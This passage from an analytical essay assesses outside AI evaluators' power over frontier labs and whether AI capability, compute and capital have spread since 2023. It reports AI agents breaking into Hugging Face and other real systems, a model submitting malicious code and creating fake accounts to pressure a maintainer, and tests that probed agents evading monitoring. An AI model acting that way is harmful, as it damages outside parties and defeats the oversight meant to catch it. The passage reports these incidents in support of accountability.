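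None of these evaluators can stop a release. If METR finds a serious flaw, tells Anthropic and publishes a warning, Anthropic can still release the model. The warning might persuade customers to wait or politicians to intervene, but METR can't make them do either. Gyges points out that bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compares its evaluators, have a government's authority behind them, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

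Public institutes are in a slightly stronger position because they belong to governments that have other powers. CAISI can't block a model, but the US government can, as its export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. A worrying CAISI result could reach officials who can act on it. The British institute can also advise ministers, though its government would find it harder to restrain a company based in California.

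Outsiders therefore gain mostly knowledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors still decide what to train and when to sell it, and a government that wants to influence those decisions has to use powers that the testing agreements don't provide.

### Where access has changed what labs do

What outside evaluators learn can still affect a lab's decisions. The strongest evidence comes from a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which METR published on 22 October. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood looked for ways OpenAI's own AI agents could misbehave undetected, and found several. When the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs. The company now monitors every such run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its October post *How we detect frontier model misalignment*.

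The researchers may not have caused all of this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to watch its training runs, and it was already describing universal monitoring when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. But the test exposed specific weaknesses that OpenAI could then repair, and the change affected what happens during training.

Cause and effect are clearer in a smaller case at Anthropic. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it found that it had missed some transcripts. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened the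 search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic found the problem itself because it looked more carefully when preparing to show its records to METR, much as a company may discover an error in its accounts while getting them ready for an auditor.

The British institute, AISI, also prompted changes at Anthropic. In July it gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a security test, with the cyber safeguards off, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and said no harm had resulted. By the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes made in response to that incident and three of the company's own. Cotra (2026)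 notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI also reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety after the summer's incidents. AISI contributed to the pressure on the labs, but their own accidents probably mattered more.

Evaluators have also changed what companies publish. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of automating research dangerously. The model had already passed most of the relevant tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's updated review. METR judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It then published a second review based on the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text (METR, 2026).

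### How far evaluators depend on the labs

The strongest evidence that evaluators depend on labs comes from METR and Redwood. After investigating the Hugging Face break-in, they said that the risk of deterring labs from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from redacted confidential information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions at OpenAI's request. Neither organisation had a financial reason to please OpenAI, yet both considered how a harsh report might affect future access. An evaluator that also needs the lab's money would have more reason to do so.

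Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have asked in a signed letter for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control over findings.

Evaluators' personal ties to labs are a further problem. One co-author of METR's November assessment of Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw. It also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit.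 But the field is small, and a rule against evaluators with friends at a frontier lab might exclude many of the people who understand frontier models.

There are also very few evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). METR's March search for weaknesses in Anthropic's agent monitoring suggests that a small team can still be useful. One staff member found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic had patched some of them by the time METR (2026) reported the results. But that was a narrow task, and six people probably can't check everything a company does, so their finding no problems is only mildly reassuring.

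Even when evaluators get good access, the public may be able to check little of their evidence. METR spent about 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work and concluded that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered.

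Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. His reason is plausible on safety grounds, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, since the details that would let a university check METR's estimate might also let a rival lab catch up. Embedded evaluators can get around this by examining a company's secrets without spreading them, but everyone else then has to trust the evaluators.

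Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks such trust is a poor basis for safety standards. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. Two honest experts could read the same private evidence and disagree, and outsiders couldn't tell who was right. She wants much more of the evidence to be public so that other researchers can argue about it and improve the methods.

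Labs can currently decline to invite back evaluators whose reports they dislike. If the law required labs to admit auditors, METR and Redwood would have less reason to worry that a harsh report might keep them out of the next investigation. Illinois will begin requiring annual audits of large developers in 2028.

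## Whether capability, compute and capital have spread since 2023

Capability has spread since mid-2023, but there is little sign that compute or capital has. Anyone with enough hardware can now download a model that is a few months behind the best commercial ones, whereas in 2023 open models were more than a year from catching up. A handful of companies have raised and spent sums that no university or ordinary start-up can match. The safety commitments probably had little to do with either trend.

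### How far open models are behind

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, then a leading open-weight model. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, compared its largest version with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tests. Llama 2 averaged 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7, on a scale where 100 is the best result of the period on each test. On this measure, open models closed the gap only in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. By then OpenAI had been selling GPT-3.5 Turbo for sixteen months, and the stronger GPT-4 for most of that time.

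The lag is now much shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the day on which each major open model's weights became public and looked back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. These are some of the results:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
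| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows until someone releases a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was almost six months behind.

The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. Raschka's 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B are counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. On SemiAnalysis's tests, open models didn't match GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 came out that December, a lag of seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't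 train a model on questions they haven't seen.

Most measures suggest that open models were closest to the lead in early 2025 and have fallen slightly further behind since. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, calculated that closed models led by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 but had almost no lead in February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. By July 2026 the lead had grown to 3.3 points, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in its earlier estimate. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figures agree fairly well with Epoch's.

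A person who can download a model may not be able to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model on the index Mozilla used, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. A small hospital with one server is therefore more than four months behind the frontier.

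### The race among the leaders

The lead among the closed labs has changed hands, but the group hasn't grown much. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread its pseudonymous author still updates, OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and OpenAI pulled ahead. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and it overtook OpenAI. Customers who wanted the strongest model had to switch suppliers, but they were still choosing among a few large American companies.

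All these comparisons use models the public can buy, and the labs have better ones. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's later estimate that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. If an open model matched Mythos three months after its release, it would be three months behind the market but seven months behind Anthropic.

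Four months is probably longer than usual, since Anthropic was unusually worried about Mythos's hacking skills. But OpenAI also has an unreleased model. In November 2026 it published a chart of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before further training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the chart shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and another from GPT-6.2 to the company's next, internal model. Loss can't be converted into months, so outsiders can't tell from the chart how far ahead that model is.

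### Compute

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The 2026 rate is close to $40 billion a year, about 90 times the 2023 figure. At that rate, Anthropic spends more in three days than Britain paid for the Isambard-AI supercomputer.

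OpenAI's spending has tripled each year while Anthropic's has quadrupled. At those rates, Anthropic's budget more than doubles relative to OpenAI's in three years. Compute has become more evenly divided between the two labs, but the gap between them and any company whose budget grew more slowly has widened. Concentration measured across only these two labs has probably fallen, but it could have risen if the measure includes university laboratories and start-ups.

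Spending is only a rough guide to who holds the chips, because labs rent many of theirs from cloud companies and can use a lot of compute while owning very little. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft and Meta each bought about 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023. For 2024, it estimated 485,000 chips of that generation for Microsoft and 224,000 for Meta, the next largest American buyer. These counts leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design. Microsoft's total also includes chips that OpenAI used.

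### Capital

Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $4 billion in the spring of 2023 and OpenAI at a little under $30 billion. By late 2026, Anthropic's reported valuation was about $1.5 trillion and OpenAI's was about $1.4 trillion. As with compute, Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI, and both have pulled far ahead of everyone else.

Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous stock-market flotation, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That would pay for two years of compute at the company's third-quarter rate. If its spending keeps quadrupling every year, the money would last about one year, not counting revenue. Even so, Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the first constraint on the growth of frontier compute. A lab that investors trust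 can buy chips about as fast as suppliers can deliver them.

The cloud companies invest even more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together put around $150 billion into buildings and equipment in 2023, and in early 2026 they told investors they expected to spend about $650 billion that year. Not all of this goes to AI, but most of the growth does.

Customers' money goes largely to closed models too. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Tom's Hardware, citing the Linux Foundation, reports that closed providers took 96 per cent of spending there between May and September 2025. By late 2025, open models handled almost a third of the text on the platform, so they earned less than a tenth as much as closed models for the same amount of text. The order among closed providers still changes. Google overtook Anthropic in daily spending on OpenRouter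 for the first time in 2026 after releasing Gemini 4 Neon, according to HeadTopics' *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に*, a Japanese news summary.

### What people download

The most careful measurement of concentration in AI covers open models, which are almost all free. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the complete download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing these models, from June 2020 to August 2025, which includes 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

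Raw download counts would have been misleading because some software automatically fetches the same old model thousands of times without anyone using it. The researchers therefore counted one download per user per day, dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, and for their main trends included only downloads within a year of a model's creation. In some analyses they also credited downloads of an adapted model to the developer of the original.

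They then calculated the HHI and the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when every participant has an equal share, to 1, when one has everything. The Gini coefficient reflects the whole distribution, including the thousands of developers whose models hardly anyone downloads and who barely affect the HHI.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads, and the United States had more than 60 per cent. On the 10,000-point scale, the HHI in 2021 was about 3,000 for developers and 6,000 for countries. (The paper's sentence pairs these figures the other way round, but a country with a 60 per cent share adds 3,600 points by itself.)

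Concentration then fell steeply. Companies accounted for 69 per cent of downloads up to 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 37 per cent in 2025. The share for individuals with no listed affiliation rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Longpre and colleagues trace the start of the change to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download from August 2022. Hobbyists made thousands of small add-ons for it, many of them to imitate a particular artistic style.

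In 2025 concentration began to rise again, this time around Chinese companies. China's share of downloads of models less than a year old reached 17.1 per cent in the year to August 2025, ahead of the United States with 15.8 per cent. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had 14 per cent. However, more than half of the downloads were of models from unaffiliated users or international online groups, which the researchers didn't assign to any country.

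Qwen has become more widely used since. The newsletter Technically reports that users downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times in February 2026, more than the next eight competitors combined. The newsletter also cites a finding by the ATOM project, which tracks open models, that 70 per cent of developers who adapt existing models had built on Qwen, while the share using Meta's Llama fell from about 40 to 10 per cent. Developers can choose from two million models, but much of what they download and build on now comes from Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

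Downloads are a poor proxy for revenue because they are free. A student who downloads a model and uses it once adds as much to the count as a company that downloads it once and serves a million customers. Download counts also exclude closed models such as GPT-6.2 and Claude. The HHI for downloads could therefore fall almost to zero even if one closed lab had every paying customer.

Download counts are an even worse guide to frontier capability. The median downloaded model had 406 million parameters in 2025, up slightly from 326 million in 2023, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. The mean rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion because some users downloaded very large models, but most people downloaded small tools, such as programs that sort text or repair faces in generated images. Longpre and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about who could build the next frontier system, although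 they are good evidence that more people take part in building and adapting open models.

### What brought open models closer

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the companies that did most to narrow the gap, signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. Meta signed both, but neither included a commitment to release Llama's weights. Firms may publish weights to undercut rivals, attract developers or win influence abroad, and those reasons apply whether or not they have made safety commitments.

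More efficient training methods also helped capability spread. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Isambard-AI could in principle do 10²⁶ operations in about a year and a half, if each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and training runs at 40 per cent of that.

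backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, an online comment, draws the worrying conclusion that trailing developers with unmonitored chips may soon be able to build dangerous models. A reply to the comment points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The bigger obstacle for a university is that it doesn't know Anthropic's methods. To discover such methods a lab has to run a great many experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

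Some methods also mainly help those who already have a lot of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with hypothetical numbers. If the inventor of mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, published it, a small lab's run of 10²⁰ operations might become 1.1 times as efficient and a large lab's run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient.

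Reinforcement learning spread more quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept the method secret, but DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, 130 days later. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, summarised in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, shows how much reinforcement learning can add to a model's capability. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index and GPT-4o scores 127. The later o3 scores 149 with a loss of 0.902.

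Chinese labs have gained a lot from being close behind American ones. They train on American models' answers, copy techniques that others have already shown to work, and read what American researchers publish. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if its labs couldn't follow American ones. The estimate is rough, but it implies that following shortens the lag by about seven months, which is longer than the lag Raschka measured for any open model in the table.

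American chip rules work against the spread of capability. After a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with the data-centre company Megaspeed, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly postponed releases because it has fewer chips. If better defences against distillation also slow Zhipu's competitors, the gap between Chinese and American models, now three to six months, could widen to about nine.

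AI systems that do research may soon matter more than any of this. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25 per cent).

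The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, so a university group of ten would need $6 million a year to work the same way. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and it can use them before anyone else. If agents keep improving, a small lead could help a lab gain a larger one. The leading labs' progress doesn't yet show this clearly. Open models have fallen only about a month further behind on Epoch's measure, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic has progressed faster mostly because it got later the reinforcement learning gains that OpenAI had in 2024.

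### A world without the commitments

The commitments caused a change only if something would have turned out differently had no company promised anything since 2023. If they spread capability, open models would be further behind without them, perhaps because DeepSeek or Moonshot would not have read a safety report that helped them. If they concentrated capability, there would be more frontier labs without them, including some that closed or gave up because they couldn't afford the audits. If they affected compute, companies would have bought a different number of chips without them.

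The timing gives little support to any of these. Much of the fall in large companies' share of downloads followed the release of Stable Diffusion, which came almost a year before the first White House ceremony. Open models gained most between early 2024 and early 2025. The main new promise of that period was to publish safety frameworks, which don't explain how to train a model.

Comparing signatories with non-signatories doesn't support the case either. Meta signed and lost most of its following among developers, while Alibaba gained one without signing, but this doesn't show that Meta's promises held it back. Zhipu also signed and stayed competitive for most of the period. It never published the framework it had promised, so the promise can hardly have been a burden.

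Companies disclosed less about their models in 2025 than in 2024, and the gap between open and closed models stopped shrinking at about the same time. This fits the idea that openness spreads capability, but companies mostly stopped disclosing training data and compute, which the commitments never covered. Closed labs were also getting large gains from reinforcement learning at the time, which is enough to explain why the gap stopped shrinking.

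The commitments most plausibly affect capability through the Frontier Model Forum, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compare ways to detect distillation. If this eliminated even a quarter of the seven months Chinese labs gain by following, the gap would widen by almost two months. But these companies have commercial reasons to stop others from copying their products, so they would probably have fought distillation without the forum, though less effectively.

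Amodei claims a different kind of influence, through hiring. In his account of a "Race to the Top", candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice are asked to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This may well be true of safety practices, but copying Anthropic's evaluations to attract staff doesn't give a company Anthropic's chips or its lead.

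The commitments may also have affected what governments did. If the promises of 2023 persuaded Congress to wait, they may have prevented an early law restricting open weights and so helped capability spread. They may equally have prevented a law giving regulators a veto over the largest labs. Nobody can check either possibility without knowing what Congress would otherwise have passed, and Congress has often failed to regulate technology companies even when they made no promises.

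### Anthropic's delay

A slowdown affects capability directly. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers have moved from improving models' capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and put sensitive training on isolated computers.

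A six-week delay to a large training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement. The effect is small because smaller research projects continue during the delay. A team that spends the six weeks finding better methods can use them when the run starts, so it gets back most of the lost time.

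Anthropic's other experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, would have more effect if the company continued it. Lifland estimates that it would delay an AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and one that can do nearly all office work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

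Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got a similar answer for superintelligence, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not an independent check. They explain that a waiting period causes little delay because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

Delaying dangerous capabilities can do little to spread capability. In a hypothetical race where all developers advance at the same speed, Anthropic is half a month ahead of Google, one month ahead of OpenAI and three months ahead of the best open model. If Anthropic then stops completely for six weeks while the others continue, Google takes the lead, a month ahead of Anthropic, and OpenAI moves into second place. The best open model is two and a half months behind the leader instead of three.

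In this example, six weeks of restraint brought open models only half a month closer to the frontier, because Anthropic led Google by only that much. A delay by one lab can't narrow the gap by more than that lab's lead over the next one. Anthropic's rivals are close enough for this limit to matter. Amodei wrote that even Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind the leading American labs, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A delay like Anthropic's therefore mostly changes the order of the leading labs, and it may not change even that, because research continued during the delay.

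Holding back a release can make capability more concentrated. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Meanwhile, its own staff can use models that nobody else can buy, although they may not use a new model for capabilities research for 14 days. Labs that are behind also lose models to learn from. ChinaTalk's article argues that if American labs held models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to copy, so the true gap between them would probably stay the same or grow.

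A slowdown by all the leading labs would do more to help those behind them, but Amodei doesn't want all of them to catch up. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's argument that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. He therefore combines slower training at home with tight controls on chips for China. His plan might let smaller American companies catch up somewhat while keeping China as far behind as possible.

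Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that labs adopt common limits on pretraining loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This could spread capability further, because the leaders would stop at the limit and other labs could catch up to it. But pretraining loss is an imperfect measure of capability. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), so it would reach a limit first, although o3 is much more capable. Labs waiting at the limit could keep improving their models with reinforcement learning, and those with the most chips could do the most of it.
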